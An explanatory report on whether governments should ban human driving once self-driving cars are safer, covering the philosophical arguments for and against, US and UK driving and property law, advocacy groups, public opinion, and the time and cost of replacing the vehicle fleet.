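An act can be wrong without justifying a law against it. To argue from a moral duty to a law, Bhargava and Berkey compare self-driving cars with compulsory vaccination. People who refuse a vaccine can infect others, and they also weaken herd immunity, the protection a community gets when nearly everyone is immune. Similarly, people who keep driving endanger others and, Bhargava and Berkey argue, reduce the benefit to those who have switched. They cite European Commission figures that self-driving cars would save 1,100 American lives a year when they make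 up 10% of vehicles, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. On those figures, each tenth of the fleet that switches between 50% and 90% saves an average of about 3,000 lives a year, compared with 1,100 for the first tenth.

The herd immunity part of the comparison is doubtful. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers even though humans drive nearly all the cars around them, much as a vaccine might protect people when few others had taken it. In the earlier simple model of two-car crashes, switching the first tenth of the fleet also saves more lives than switching the last tenth. Herd immunity is a better comparison for road capacity, where much of the gain may come only when nearly every car drives itself. But Bhargava and Berkey's case does not depend on herd immunity, because each person who switches makes the road a little safer whatever everyone else does.

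They think a rule about cars would be easier to defend than compulsory vaccination, because it doesn't require injecting anyone. They add that vaccines carry small risks, whereas a self-driving car only reduces a risk that people already face. This second claim is too strong, because self-driving cars also bring new risks, such as crashes caused by a faulty update or a cyberattack. A very careful driver could end up in more danger than before.

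The law that Bhargava and Berkey propose is milder than their moral conclusion. They would ban the production and sale of new human-driven cars for public roads, but people could keep driving older cars for a transition period and, for a time, still buy used ones. An immediate ban on driving would leave many people who can't afford a new car with no way to get to work. Before self-driving cars become as cheap as ordinary ones, governments could offer tax credits for them, tax human-driven cars or buy human-driven cars back from their owners. Bhargava and Berkey also think carmakers should refuse to fit self-driving cars with a manual mode for people who enjoy driving, even if customers would pay for it.

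Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, argue that human-driven cars should be banned from "regular traffic" once self-driving cars are significantly safer. They expect car enthusiasts to resist, so they also propose a way to reconcile the ban with many people's fondness for driving. A ban limited to regular traffic would still allow driving elsewhere, such as on race tracks. Carmakers might also let people steer on ordinary roads while software blocked dangerous moves. That would preserve some of the pleasure, though drivers would have less control the more often the software stepped in.

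### Ratoff's reply

The philosopher Ratoff accepts that self-driving cars may save many lives, and even that people may have a moral duty to use them. He denies that the government may force people to do so. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The state may forbid an activity only if it violates the rights of other people.
2. Someone who drives on public roads instead of using a self-driving car does not violate anyone's rights.
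3. Therefore, the state may not require people to use self-driving cars.

Ratoff begins with the harm principle, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* in 1859. Mill held that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others, never just for that person's own good. Ratoff takes "harm" to mean a violation of rights. He argues that if harm included every kind of suffering, the state could forbid divorce because of the pain it causes.

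If Ratoff is right about the harm principle, Dorf can't justify a ban just by pointing to the lives it would save. Ratoff argues that rights take priority over the general good. Even if taking 99.9% of Jeff Bezos's fortune would make the world much better off, he says, the government would have no right to do it. People who believe in very strong property rights will find this convincing. Others may think that preventing thousands of deaths is a better reason for coercion than redistributing money, or that drivers would give up less than Bezos would.

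The harm principle also gives little guidance until someone specifies which rights people have, as the philosopher Holtug has objected. Ratoff replies that everyone who accepts the principle must still agree that the state should leave alone any activity that violates no rights. That is true, but Sparrow and Howard dispute that driving is such an activity.

Ratoff agrees with them that people have a right not to face unnecessary risks, which would explain why it is wrong to speed recklessly through a neighbourhood. He also agrees that human driving would become an unnecessary risk, since a self-driving car could provide the same transport with less danger. But he points out that running on the pavement is also an unnecessary risk, since he could knock someone over and could have used the treadmill in his garage instead, yet nobody thinks his run violates anyone's rights. He concludes that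 the right covers only *significant* unnecessary risks, meaning those above some threshold.

To show that human driving falls below the threshold, he compares it with a drive for pleasure. Suppose a human driver puts other people at risk X on a trip, and a self-driving car would put them at a smaller risk Y. Someone who drives for fun instead of staying at home adds a risk of X. Someone who needs to make the trip and drives instead of using a self-driving car adds only X − Y, because the self-driving car would also have put people at some risk.

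Since X − Y is less than X, driving to work could violate other people's rights only if an equally long drive for pleasure did too. Ratoff thinks a pleasure drive obviously violates nobody's rights. If that is right, choosing to drive to work doesn't either.

### Testing the threshold

Ratoff supports his claim about pleasure drives with American figures for 2014, when 32,675 people died over 3,026 billion vehicle miles. He describes this as one death for every 1.08 million miles. The correct rate is 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles, or one for every 93 million.

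The correction helps his argument. By his figure, a 3,000-mile drive across the country would have about a 1 in 360 chance of a death, which is too high to be the "minute" probability he claims. By the correct figure, the chance is about 1 in 31,000, and for a 20-mile pleasure drive it is about 1 in 4.6 million. Those odds include the driver's own death, so the average risk to other people is even lower.

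Even if self-driving cars never crashed, so that Y was zero, a person who chose to drive would add exactly X, the same as a pleasure driver. If pleasure drives are acceptable, then on Ratoff's reasoning no improvement in self-driving cars could make ordinary driving a violation of rights.

Bhargava and Berkey avoid this result by rejecting the claim about pleasure drives. They accept that driving on public roads just for fun is often wrong even today. Their position is consistent, though few drivers would agree with it.

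Another possible reply is that Ratoff's two drivers are not alike. He counts the pleasure drive as unnecessary because the driver could enjoy television or the piano instead, but someone who loves driving doesn't get the same pleasure from either. A pleasure drive might be acceptable because nothing less dangerous provides that pleasure. This would not excuse a bored commuter, since a self-driving car would provide everything the commuter gets from driving to work.

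Ratoff also wants to keep the laws against speeding and drunk driving, which he thinks forbid much larger risks. His threshold makes this difficult. If a pleasure drive that adds X is acceptable, the threshold must be at least X. A driver who is *k* times as dangerous as usual adds this much risk compared with driving normally:

added risk = (*k* − 1) × X

That is more than X only if *k* is greater than 2. Ratoff can therefore condemn driving at 150 mph (his own example) or driving while very drunk, but not anything that less than doubles the usual risk.

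A threshold of doubling the risk of a death leaves out a lot of behaviour that the law forbids. A common rule of thumb in road safety is that the risk of a fatal crash rises with the fourth power of speed, so driving at 35 mph in a 30 mph zone would raise the risk by about 85%, which is below the threshold. A couple of drinks that made a driver 50% more dangerous would also fall below it. Ratoff also approves of the law that requires indicator lights, but signalling by hand instead probably wouldn't double the risk of a death.

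Ratoff could reply that laws need to be simple, and that a speed limit has to forbid some fairly harmless speeding to stop the dangerous kind. But a supporter of a ban could make the same argument, since forbidding all human driving would be a simple way to keep drunk, sleepy and reckless drivers off the road. Ratoff could instead lower the threshold enough to condemn mild speeding, but that would condemn pleasure drives too.

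### One trip or millions

The risk that driving kills someone is negligible on one short trip but adds up over a lifetime. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 720,000 miles. At the American death rate for 2025, that much driving would produce about 0.008 deaths, or one for every 126 such drivers. If self-driving cars were 80% safer, there would be about one extra death for every 160 people who chose to drive themselves for a lifetime. Across the United States, an all-self-driving fleet might save 11,000 to 23,000 lives a year, according to the earlier estimate.

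Ratoff's example of the runner doesn't show whether to judge these risks one at a time or together. Running on the pavement does little harm either way, because even millions of runners kill very few people. A single car trip is also nearly harmless, but all car trips together kill tens of thousands of people.

Turner also thinks a risk must be significant before people have to avoid it, but he applies this test to a whole practice. His principle is that it is wrong to continue a harmful practice if a less harmful alternative is affordable, accessible and serves the same purpose. To avoid absurd results, he adds that the practice must do significant harm and the alternative must do significantly less. Human driving easily meets both conditions if self-driving cars are as safe as their supporters hope. Turner cites Ratoff's calculation that even a 10% cut in road deaths would save about 135,000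 lives a year worldwide. Using the WHO's latest count, the figure would be about 116,000.

He does not think his moral principle alone justifies a legal ban on the more harmful practice, but he thinks it can support legal requirements when people are slow to switch.

Müller and Gogoll argue that people tolerate the risks of traffic because they get something in return, not because the risks fall below a threshold. They use a thought experiment about a hand grenade, adapted from a libertarian argument for compulsory vaccination, to argue that the risks are not negligible and that people would not accept them without some benefit. At present, most people endangered by other people's cars also benefit from using cars themselves. That bargain would look much worse to a passenger in a self-driving car, because human drivers would still endanger the passenger without facing similar danger in return.

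It makes more sense to add the risks together when deciding on a law, because the law applies to everyone. One car's exhaust does no noticeable harm, but few people conclude that governments must let car owners pollute as much as they like. Müller and Gogoll note that driving is a simpler case than pollution, because one driver is usually responsible for a particular injury.

Justifying a ban by the total risk from a country's human drivers can be unfair to individuals. A careful driver on a quiet road adds much less than average to that total but would lose the same freedom as a reckless one. A government could try much stricter licence tests first. These might remove some of the worst drivers, but they would not stop a skilled driver from driving drunk or falling asleep at the wheel.

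### Whether there is a right to drive

Ratoff argues that driving violates nobody else's rights. Another argument against a ban is that people have a specific right to drive. Kranak (2020), in *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, tried to derive such a right from less controversial rights, such as freedom of movement, and concluded that the attempt fails.

Freedom of movement is not enough reason to oppose a ban on human driving if self-driving cars will take people anywhere they could have driven, even though people would lose control of the wheel. It would be a good reason if the cars served only certain areas or did not operate in snow, because a ban would then keep people from places they could once reach.

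Kranak then looked at the consequences of allowing people to drive, considering both the argument that the state should protect drivers from themselves and the costs that driving imposes on others. He defended a right to drive, but only on non-public roads, because of the danger to non-drivers and the damage to property. In practice, that is close to what supporters of a ban want.

### Driving as a skill

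Crawford (2023), a political philosopher, thinks this kind of argument overlooks what driving is like. In an interview after a ride in a driverless car in San Francisco, he compared a car to a bicycle, which can come to feel like an extension of the rider's body. A light, simple car gives its driver direct control and plenty of feedback from the road. He thinks people enjoy this because it increases their powers. Passengers are passive, and Crawford fears that people who give up one skill after another for convenience and safety will become dependent on machines they don't understand.

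Crawford's book *Why We Drive* (2020) connects this with politics. He writes that "to drive is to exercise one's skill at being free", as quoted in Mind Matters' *The Political Case Against Self-Driving Cars* (2020). According to the Claremont Review of Books, he means self-government both as controlling one's own car with skill and responsibility and as having a say in how a society gets around. Drivers also have to cooperate with strangers at junctions and in merging traffic, which Daramus (2021), a mostly sympathetic reviewer, describes as part of the freedom that Crawford values.

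Crawford worries about who would be in charge if governments outlawed human driving. He imagines a few technology companies running a city's transport with secret software that voters could neither inspect nor control. The companies could use their terms of service to decide who was allowed to travel, and someone could disable a car remotely. In *Algorithmic Governance and Political Legitimacy*, an earlier American Affairs essay on algorithms in general, he argued that people cannot rationally agree to decisions that even the programmers can't explain.

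These fears are reasonable, but they are mostly about how companies and governments would behave. A law could limit remote shutdowns, guarantee everyone access to transport and let regulators inspect the software. Allowing people to drive would not be enough to solve the problem, because a human-driven car with an internet connection may also be open to remote control. A ban would still make these legal protections far more important, because people who were refused a ride could no longer drive themselves.

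The value of driving as a skill is harder to replace. This directly challenges Bhargava and Berkey, whose argument requires giving up driving to be only a modest sacrifice. It would be for many commuters, but for someone like Crawford, driving is closer to a way of life. A race track would be a poor substitute because it doesn't take the driver anywhere. Crawford also admits that he would sometimes want a driverless car. Other people's freedom is at stake too, including that of people who can't drive because of age or disability, whom self-driving cars could allow to travel alone for the first time.

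Crawford calls driverless cars "an expensive solution to a non-problem" and says that "humans are actually pretty good at driving". One death for every 91 million miles does suggest that they are, but 36,640 deaths in a year are a serious problem however skilled the average driver is. Crawford gives good reasons for people to value driving, but he does not show that pedestrians should accept more danger so that others can enjoy it. Daramus says that Crawford's book also underplays the environmental harm of driving, which falls on other people too.

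### Danger to drivers and danger to others

These arguments differ over which prevented deaths count in favor of a ban. Dorf's total of lives saved includes people who would have died through their own bad driving. Sparrow and Howard, and Bhargava and Berkey, rely on the danger to others, which Ratoff thinks is the only kind of danger that could justify a law. For example, if a ban saved 20,000 lives a year, including 8,000 drivers who would have caused their own deaths, Dorf could count all 20,000, but someone who accepts the harm principle could count only 12,000.

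Passengers fall somewhere in between. An adult who gets into a friend's car has accepted some of the risk, but a small child in the back seat has not. Pedestrians and cyclists are the clearest third parties, and they made up 21% of American road deaths in 2024.

Dorf says there is at least an intelligible argument for letting adults choose whether to wear a helmet or a seat belt, although a motorcyclist who dies may leave orphans for others to support. He thinks the case for banning human driving is especially strong because many of the people a ban would protect are in other vehicles.

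The difference would affect what a ban covered. A government trying to save the most lives would have good reason to ban motorcycles, since more than 6,000 American motorcyclists died in 2024. But Bhargava and Berkey say that their principle does not forbid riding merely because it is dangerous for the rider. Their kind of argument is also stronger in a busy city, where a mistake is likely to hurt someone else, than on an empty country road, where the driver may be the only person in danger. It would therefore support banning human driving in city centres before rural roads.

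Bhargava and Berkey would not require people to use a self-driving car that put them in more danger than driving themselves would. An unusually careful driver might therefore be free to keep driving until the cars improved, even if the cars were already safer for everyone else.

If self-driving cars are good at avoiding other people's mistakes, human drivers would pose the least risk to people in other cars just when a ban became practical. Pedestrians and cyclists would benefit less, because they could not dodge a car any better than before.

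These arguments about rights offer little support for a ban meant to reduce congestion. Bhargava and Berkey's principle covers only death and injury, and someone who holds up traffic by driving does not violate anyone's rights in Ratoff's sense. To justify such a ban, a government would have to show that the time saved was worth more than the freedom lost, and that charging people to use busy roads would not achieve much the same thing.

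## Drivers' rights in law and public debate

An American legislature could probably ban human driving on public roads without violating the federal Constitution, because courts treat driving as something the state licenses, not as a fundamental right. Politics is the bigger obstacle. Most Americans don't yet feel comfortable riding in a self-driving car, and recent proposals in several states would restrict those cars instead of human drivers.

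### Driving and the right to travel

Every state requires drivers to have a licence and can suspend it. People who lose theirs sometimes argue that this violates the right to travel, which the Supreme Court recognizes though the Constitution doesn't name it. But that right mainly stops states from treating newcomers worse than long-term residents. In two leading cases that FindLaw summarizes, the Court ruled that states could not make new arrivals wait for welfare payments (1969) or withhold benefits from people who had just moved in (1999).

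The closest precedent for a driving ban is probably *Miller v. Reed* (1999), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The state refused to renew the licence Donald Miller had held for 23 years because he would not give his social security number, an act he considered close to a sin. He argued that cars are so important in modern life that the right to travel must include driving one. The judges held that he had lost only one way of travelling, "in a car driven by himself", and that he had no fundamental right to drive.

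They quoted a 1977 case in which the Rhode Island Supreme Court called a similar claim "utterly frivolous", since the plaintiff could still take public transport or ride with a licensed driver. That reasoning applies well to a ban on human driving, because people could still make the journey in a self-driving car.

California's courts also decided, in *McGue v. Sillas* (1978), that the cost and inconvenience of using other transport did not make driving a fundamental right. In *Tolces v. Trask* (1999), they allowed a licence suspension unrelated to how safely the man drove. The California Supreme Court has accepted that driving is an important part of life in the state and that licence holders deserve some legal protection. But it rejected a driver's argument that lawmakers had to choose a penalty less restrictive than a six-month suspension. By the same logic, a legislature would not have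 to try stricter licence tests before banning human driving.

Driving isn't a fundamental right, so a law restricting it generally only has to be a rational way of pursuing a legitimate aim. A ban would pass that test easily if self-driving cars were clearly safer. If driving were a fundamental right, the government would need a compelling reason to restrict it and would have to restrict it as little as possible.

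Drivers have a right to fair procedure. In *Miranda v. City of Casa Grande*, a man claimed that a police officer had lied while testifying at a hearing about his licence. The Ninth Circuit treated this as a complaint about procedure, because there is no federal right to the licence itself. A hearing can help someone accused of driving drunk, but it would do little for people who lost their licences under a law that applied to everyone.

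None of these cases involved a ban on all human driving, though. The plaintiffs could still get around, partly because other people could drive them. If a ban covered an area with no bus or self-driving car service, residents could argue that they could no longer travel at all, and a court might well agree.

Congress could probably ban human driving nationally under its power over interstate commerce. In *Hands Off the Wheel*, the law professor Pearl (2020) points out that Congress can also discourage risky products through taxes and influence state laws through federal spending. It used spending this way in 1984, when it threatened to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. States have broad powers to ban dangerous products, but a court might strike down a state ban that interfered too much with interstate trade.

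### Compensation for cars that people could no longer drive

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Hodges and La Fetra (2025), in *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado*, quote the Supreme Court's main test for a physical taking, which is whether the government has taken the property for itself or someone else, or has only restricted what the owner can do with it.

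If the government seized people's cars, it would almost certainly have to pay the owners. A driving ban would leave the cars with their owners, so it would count as a restriction on use. Owners seldom win compensation for such restrictions. Courts usually judge them case by case, weighing how much value the owner has lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected and what kind of action the government took.

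A dispute over gun magazines suggests how judges might think about cars. California banned magazines that hold more than ten rounds, including ones people already owned. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that the law was not, on its face, a taking. According to Justia's *Duncan v. Bonta*, the judges reasoned that the government acquired nothing and that owners could modify or sell their magazines. The court rejected the claim again in 2025, according to the gun control lawyers at Everytown Law.

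Car owners would have similar options. They could convert their cars if conversion kits worked, sell them abroad or keep them to use on private land. But a national ban would leave very few American buyers, so an ordinary family car might be worth only what an exporter or scrap dealer would pay. The owner would therefore have a better claim than someone who could sell a magazine in another state.

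The law may also change. In *Duncan v. Bonta* (2025), the magazine owners asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the state can dispossess people of lawfully acquired property without paying them. According to SCOTUS2A, which tracks gun cases, the petition is on hold, probably until the Court decides two rifle cases it heard on 2 December 2026.

A long notice period would make it less important whether the Constitution requires Congress to pay car owners for a ban on human driving. If Congress announced the ban 20 years ahead, most of today's cars would wear out before it began, and people who bought a car in the meantime would know how long they could drive it. Congress could also choose to pay owners even if the Constitution did not require it.

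Britain also requires a licence to drive, and Parliament could ban driving with an ordinary law that no court could strike down. Judges could only declare the law incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property but lets governments control how people use it. Parliament compensated handgun owners when it made them surrender their guns in 1997, but not hunters when it banned hunting with dogs in 2004, and the hunters lost their case in Britain's highest court. A driving ban would be more like the hunting ban, since people would keep their cars.

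For now, British proposals would regulate cars more than drivers. *Driving Law Shake-Up Announced*, by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, lists reforms under consideration that include compulsory automatic braking and lane-keeping systems in newly registered cars from 2028.

### Musk and Hoffman

Musk made his remark about outlawing human driving at a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia in March 2015. "You can't have a person driving a two-ton death machine," he said (Roberts, 2015, *Elon Musk*). Later that day he wrote on Twitter that Tesla was strongly in favor of letting people drive and always would be. He added that the public might outlaw human-driven cars once self-driving ones were safer, but he hoped it would not. He also expected older cars to stay on the road for some time (Korosec, 2015, *Elon Musk*).

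Musk was predicting a ban rather than calling for one, and more recently he has predicted that people will mostly stop driving by choice. In October 2024 he compared using a petrol car that can't drive itself to "riding a horse and using a flip phone", according to Fortune (2024). In May 2026 he forecast that self-driving cars would probably cover 90% of all distance driven within ten years, and perhaps within five, and that driving your own car would then be "quite a niche thing". The Truth About Cars' *Tesla CEO Musk Expects Expansion of Self-Driving Cars Without Monitors in 2026* notes that most of his earlier forecasts about the technology were far from accurate. In 2015 he had already called self-driving almost "a solved problem".

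Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a friend of Musk, called for restrictions in *Driving in the Networked Age*, an essay he wrote after Musk's remark. He argued that society should move to self-driving cars as fast as possible, including by "prohibiting human-driven cars in many contexts". He would still let people drive on race tracks, in large parks set aside for driving, on very remote public roads and where terrain or weather made automation difficult. He suggested that cities start by reserving some streets or whole downtowns for driverless cars.

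Hoffman thought the time saved would matter even more than the lives saved. He estimated that 210 million American drivers, each driving 101 minutes a day, spend about 5.3 billion hours a year at the wheel. Those figures give about 129 billion hours. His total is roughly the number of days, so he understated the time by a factor of about 24.

He also argued that mixing human and computer drivers is dangerous. He cited Stanford research in which people who took back control from a partly automated car needed ten seconds to drive even as well as a drunk driver and a minute to recover fully. That is a good reason to avoid cars that hand control back at short notice, but it is weak evidence about people who drive ordinary cars and never stop paying attention.

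### The Human Driving Association

Alex Roy, who once set a record for driving across the United States, founded the Human Driving Association in early 2018. He was responding to a proposal by Robin Chase, a former head of the car-sharing company Zipcar, that self-driving cars in dense cities operate in fleets. The association had 10,000 members by 2019, according to a New Yorker article quoted by UnHerd (2019).

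In The Drive's *This Is the Human Driving Manifesto*, Roy called driving "a privilege, not a right" and asked for a constitutional amendment to create a right to drive. These positions are largely compatible. Courts have said that no such right exists, so drivers who want one would need either the courts to change their position or an amendment, which three-quarters of the states would have to approve.

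Roy made several other demands:

- Every vehicle should have a steering wheel.
- Cars should be able to run without any communications network, and connected services should be off unless the owner turns them on.
- Drivers should face tougher licence standards and regular retesting.
- Companies should publish data to support their safety claims.
- Human-driven cars should have software that stops the driver from making a dangerous mistake.

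The last demand makes the manifesto more moderate than its title suggests. Roy wanted a right to drive only "within the limits of safety technologies". If those technologies worked, a person could steer without adding much danger, and the safety case for a ban would be much weaker. Nobody has yet shown that they would give human drivers a safety record as good as Waymo's.

Roy has since become enthusiastic about self-driving cars. He spent four years at Argo AI, a self-driving company that later closed, and said in FISITA's *Driving hands-free across America* that he rides in Waymos several times a week. In January 2026 he crossed the country in a Tesla using its supervised driving system. The Drive reported that the car completed the 3,081 miles without human intervention. Roy expects that every new car will eventually be able to drive itself, but he wants "dual mode" cars that people can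 also steer. He would like to nap on the way to a race track and then drive a country road himself, with software to stop him from crashing.

His demand for a steering wheel in every vehicle has lost ground. In September 2026 Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs without steering wheels or brake pedals on the streets of Austin, according to Condon's *A Storm of Cybercabs* (2026). In July the head of NHTSA had said that the agency would "absolutely" drop the steering wheel requirement for cars that no person will ever drive, according to Popular Information's *Trump quietly clears the road for Musk’s Cybercab*. The change would allow cars without steering wheels but would not force anyone to buy one.

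### Supporters of self-driving cars who reject a ban

Some people who want many more self-driving cars also want to protect human driving. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*, published with the magazine's September 2025 poll, supports self-driving cars mainly on safety grounds. It also suggests that people resist them partly because they fear losing the right to drive, and says "Let's not do that" about taking that right away.

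The article proposes restricting only dangerous drivers. Courts sometimes let repeat drunk or reckless drivers keep their licences because those drivers have no other way to get to work or buy food. Officials hesitate to take licences from unsafe elderly drivers for similar reasons. Self-driving cars would make it easier to take these licences away, because people could still travel without driving. This policy could bring a good part of the benefit of a ban, but not all, because many fatal crashes involve people whom no court had identified as dangerous.

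Brandon Morse, writing in RedState in October 2025, also likes self-driving cars, especially for short trips and for disabled or elderly people. But he expects politicians, insurers and carmakers to push to end human driving, and he wants the Constitution to protect people's right to drive before they do. He compares a ban to taking away guns and free speech.

### The drivers' objections

Morse finds long drives so relaxing that he thinks he would have gone mad without them. Other defenders of driving care more about where a car can take people. Davis Vanguard's *Driving Is a Right, Not a Privilege* argues that cars let Black Americans leave the South, women leave their husbands and immigrants find work. In *A Future without Human Driving*, Seidman and Gaon (2020) favor phasing in a ban, but they too think something would be lost. They describe the road as a place where people of every background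 have to deal with one another.

The best reply is that most of this freedom comes from having a car rather than steering it. A woman leaving her husband needs a car that will take her anywhere at any hour without his permission. A self-driving car could do that, even for a woman who can't drive. Roy's dual-mode car is a better answer for people who would miss steering.

But a self-driving car would protect that woman only if her husband couldn't find out where it had gone. Hoffman, who supports a ban, admits that these cars can record every trip and can't work unless passengers tell them where to go. Passengers couldn't avoid this tracking as they can avoid being tracked by a phone, by leaving it at home. Supporters can reply that phones and licence-plate cameras already track many journeys, and that a law could make companies delete trip records quickly and require police to get a warrant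 before seeing them. At present, someone who doesn't trust such protections can drive an old car. A ban would remove that option, so the privacy law would have to be passed first.

Drivers also worry about depending on a few companies. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla dominate the American robotaxi market and new competitors may struggle to enter it, according to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship. Roy told FISITA that Argo AI raised almost $4 billion before it closed, and that a robotaxi company needs land for its cars and local allies in every city. Hoffman imagined that companies might take passengers past advertisers' shops or sell access to faster streets.

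People already depend on electricity companies, however, and most accept this because regulators control prices and limit when a company can cut off a customer's power. Robotaxi companies could face similar rules, and Hoffman wants public standards for how the cars choose their routes. Such rules would help less if a company went bankrupt.

Morse is more afraid of the government, and imagines a state that monitors people's movements and keeps their cars out of "restricted zones". Hoffman asks whether police could take control of a car's route to detain someone. Both ideas are plausible, since police can already use OnStar to slow a stolen car remotely.

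The state can already close roads, suspend licences and pull over human drivers, and police would have fewer excuses to stop a car that never speeds. But a single command could stop a thousand self-driving cars without the many police officers needed to stop that many human drivers. A law could require a judge's approval for each car and a public record of every command. Carmakers could also design cars to ignore outside commands, but that would conflict with Smith's proposal to let emergency crews operate a driverless car that is in their way.

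Owners of classic cars have a special reason to object, because converting a classic car would spoil much of what they like about it. An article about the Human Driving Association, excerpted in Planetizen's *Fighting for the Right to Drive in an Autonomous Future*, describes a future in which driving a 1991 Volvo could make someone an outlaw. Exempting classic cars would solve this, and relatively few people would die as a result. If classic cars covered 0.5% of American miles at the 2025 death rate, about 180 people a year would die in crashes involving them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the human-driven cars of the future to Amish buggies, which other traffic accommodates.

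Motorcycles would be a much larger exception, but a government concerned mainly with danger to other people could accept it. Neither exemption would work well at junctions without traffic lights.

Rural drivers perhaps have the strongest objection, because self-driving services may reach them last. O'Malley replies that automation could help the countryside most. The driver is the most expensive part of running a bus, so O'Malley thinks a village that now has a few buses a day could have several an hour, even overnight. That would greatly help people without cars, but a bus can't tow a trailer or carry a week's animal feed.

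The usual answer is to exempt remote areas, as Hoffman proposes. Exempting every rural road would give up much of the possible safety benefit, and rural drivers would still need a way to enter cities that had banned their cars. R Street suggests they could park at the edge of the city and continue in a self-driving car. A dual-mode car would be more convenient, since its owner could switch to self-driving at the boundary.

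### What the public thinks

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center found that seven in ten American adults were "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in a driverless car, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In The Argument's poll, 28% said their city or town should allow self-driving cars, 41% wanted a ban and 31% chose neither. Liberals, younger people and people with more education were somewhat more favorable, but no group had a majority in favor. Support was higher in the West, where more people have seen the cars.

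Neither question mentioned human driving. People who want to keep self-driving cars out of town would presumably oppose a ban on human driving, but so might people who welcome the cars, which is the position taken in The Argument. In 2018 the research company Cox Automotive asked about this more directly and found that 84% of consumers wanted the option to drive even in a self-driving car. Few of them could have ridden in a driverless car by then, so the result is weak evidence about opinion today.

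People have long feared self-driving cars. Seidman and Gaon cite a 2018 survey by the motoring organization AAA in which 71% of people were afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. Pew's figure is similar, but it measures discomfort rather than fear, so the two surveys don't prove that opinion has stayed the same. Still, most Americans clearly remain wary despite Waymo's growth.

Opinion about cars has changed quickly before. Pearl writes that angry crowds attacked cars in New York at least thirteen times in 1904, and that by 1912 the city had more motor vehicles than horse-drawn carriages. People in Chandler, Arizona, attacked self-driving vehicles nearly two dozen times in the two years to December 2018. Waymo now carries passengers in the Phoenix area every day.

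### Bills and campaigns against driverless cars

No prominent American bill would ban human driving, although an obscure one may exist. The better-known proposals would instead require a human driver. Hanson (2026) reported in *Autonomous cars in Iowa would need human drivers under proposed bills* that two bills advanced from Iowa House subcommittees in February 2026. One would require a licensed person in any self-driving vehicle operating commercially, which would rule out a service like Waymo's. The other would make the owner of a self-driving vehicle liable for its crashes and traffic violations.

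Labor unions and trial lawyers supported the Iowa bills, while carmakers opposed them. One lawmaker who voted to advance the first bill thought places such as airports might deserve an exception. According to The Argument, Washington state and Massachusetts have also considered requiring a human driver. Boston city councillor Julia Mejia told Waymo that its service would let people "choose to not support humans".

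Britain's GMB union has similar worries. On the day Wayve and Uber began carrying passengers in London, it called for a slower rollout so that the government could plan for the effect on taxi and private hire drivers. O'Malley agrees that the government should help people who lose work, but he doesn't think this justifies delay, because people will die on the roads in the meantime.

These campaigns are mostly about jobs rather than the right to drive one's own car. The Iowa rule on human drivers, for example, would apply only to commercial services. Private motorists and taxi drivers may both oppose a ban on human driving, but only taxi drivers have much to fear from robotaxis while human driving remains legal.

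People who want to restrict human driving mostly propose starting small. Pearl warns that banning it too early would infuriate the public, and she expects insurance prices, convenience and changing tastes to do more than the law to end it. She also cites research suggesting that the public accepts bans most readily when they address risks people haven't chosen, such as second-hand smoke. That would support starting in city centres, where there are many pedestrians. R Street would begin there with a toll on human-driven cars only. This would encourage people to switch to self-driving cars, but it would be a poor way to reduce congestion if empty robotaxis paid nothing.

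## The cost and regulatory burden of requiring self-driving cars

People object both to requiring self-driving cars and to restricting them. Opponents of a ban on human driving say it would force drivers to replace working cars and carmakers to build more expensive ones. Supporters of the technology say existing rules keep safer cars off the road. Someone can hold both views, because companies could be allowed to sell driverless cars without anyone being required to buy one.

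### How long the fleet takes to replace

Americans own roughly 290 million cars and light trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year. If every new vehicle drove itself, replacing the whole fleet would take at least 18 years:

290 million ÷ 16 million a year ≈ 18 years

If the fleet stays the same size, 18 years is also the average life of a vehicle. But lives vary a lot. If every vehicle lasted exactly 18 years, the average age on the road would be 9. The real average is more than 12, so some vehicles must leave the road early while others last for decades. A gamma distribution, a standard curve for lifetimes, can match both an average life of 18 years and an average age of 12.6. It gives these results for a ban on new sales:

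| Years after sales of human-driven cars end | Human-driven share of the fleet |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 20 | 20% |
| 30 | 7% |

People drive old cars less than new ones, so the human-driven share of traffic would fall faster than this. But buyers who like driving would slow the change by rushing to buy a car they can drive themselves before the deadline, as would owners who repaired old cars that they would scrap today. The table also assumes that carmakers could build 16 million self-driving cars in the first year, when the largest American fleet today has about 4,000.

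Robotaxis could speed up the transition because fewer of them would be needed to replace today's private cars. A Waymo car covers about 50,000 miles a year, a little over half of them with a passenger, while the average American vehicle covers about 11,400. Counting only the miles with a passenger, some 130 million robotaxis could replace 290 million private cars. Building that many would take about eight years at current production rates. But most people want to travel at the same times of day, so the country would need more robotaxis than that. A car that covers 50,000 miles a year might also wear out before the eight years were over.

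### What a requirement could cost and still be worthwhile

American regulators compare the cost of a safety rule with the deaths it prevents by using the value of a statistical life. This value is based on what people pay to avoid small risks, not on the worth of a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value the Department of Transportation used for 2024.

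A requirement to use self-driving cars breaks even, counting deaths alone, when its annual cost per vehicle is:

deaths avoided per year × $13.7 million ÷ 290 million vehicles

| Deaths avoided per year | Break-even cost per vehicle per year | Break-even cost over 18 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | $240 | $3,200 |
| 11,000 | $520 | $7,100 |
| 14,000 | $660 | $9,100 |
| 23,000 | $1,090 | $14,900 |
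| 36,640 (every road death) | $1,730 | $23,800 |

The last column discounts future years at 3%, because people value a benefit now more than the same benefit later. The earlier estimate was that an all-self-driving fleet would save 11,000 to 23,000 lives a year. If human-driven cars also become safer in the meantime, the upper end falls to about 14,000.

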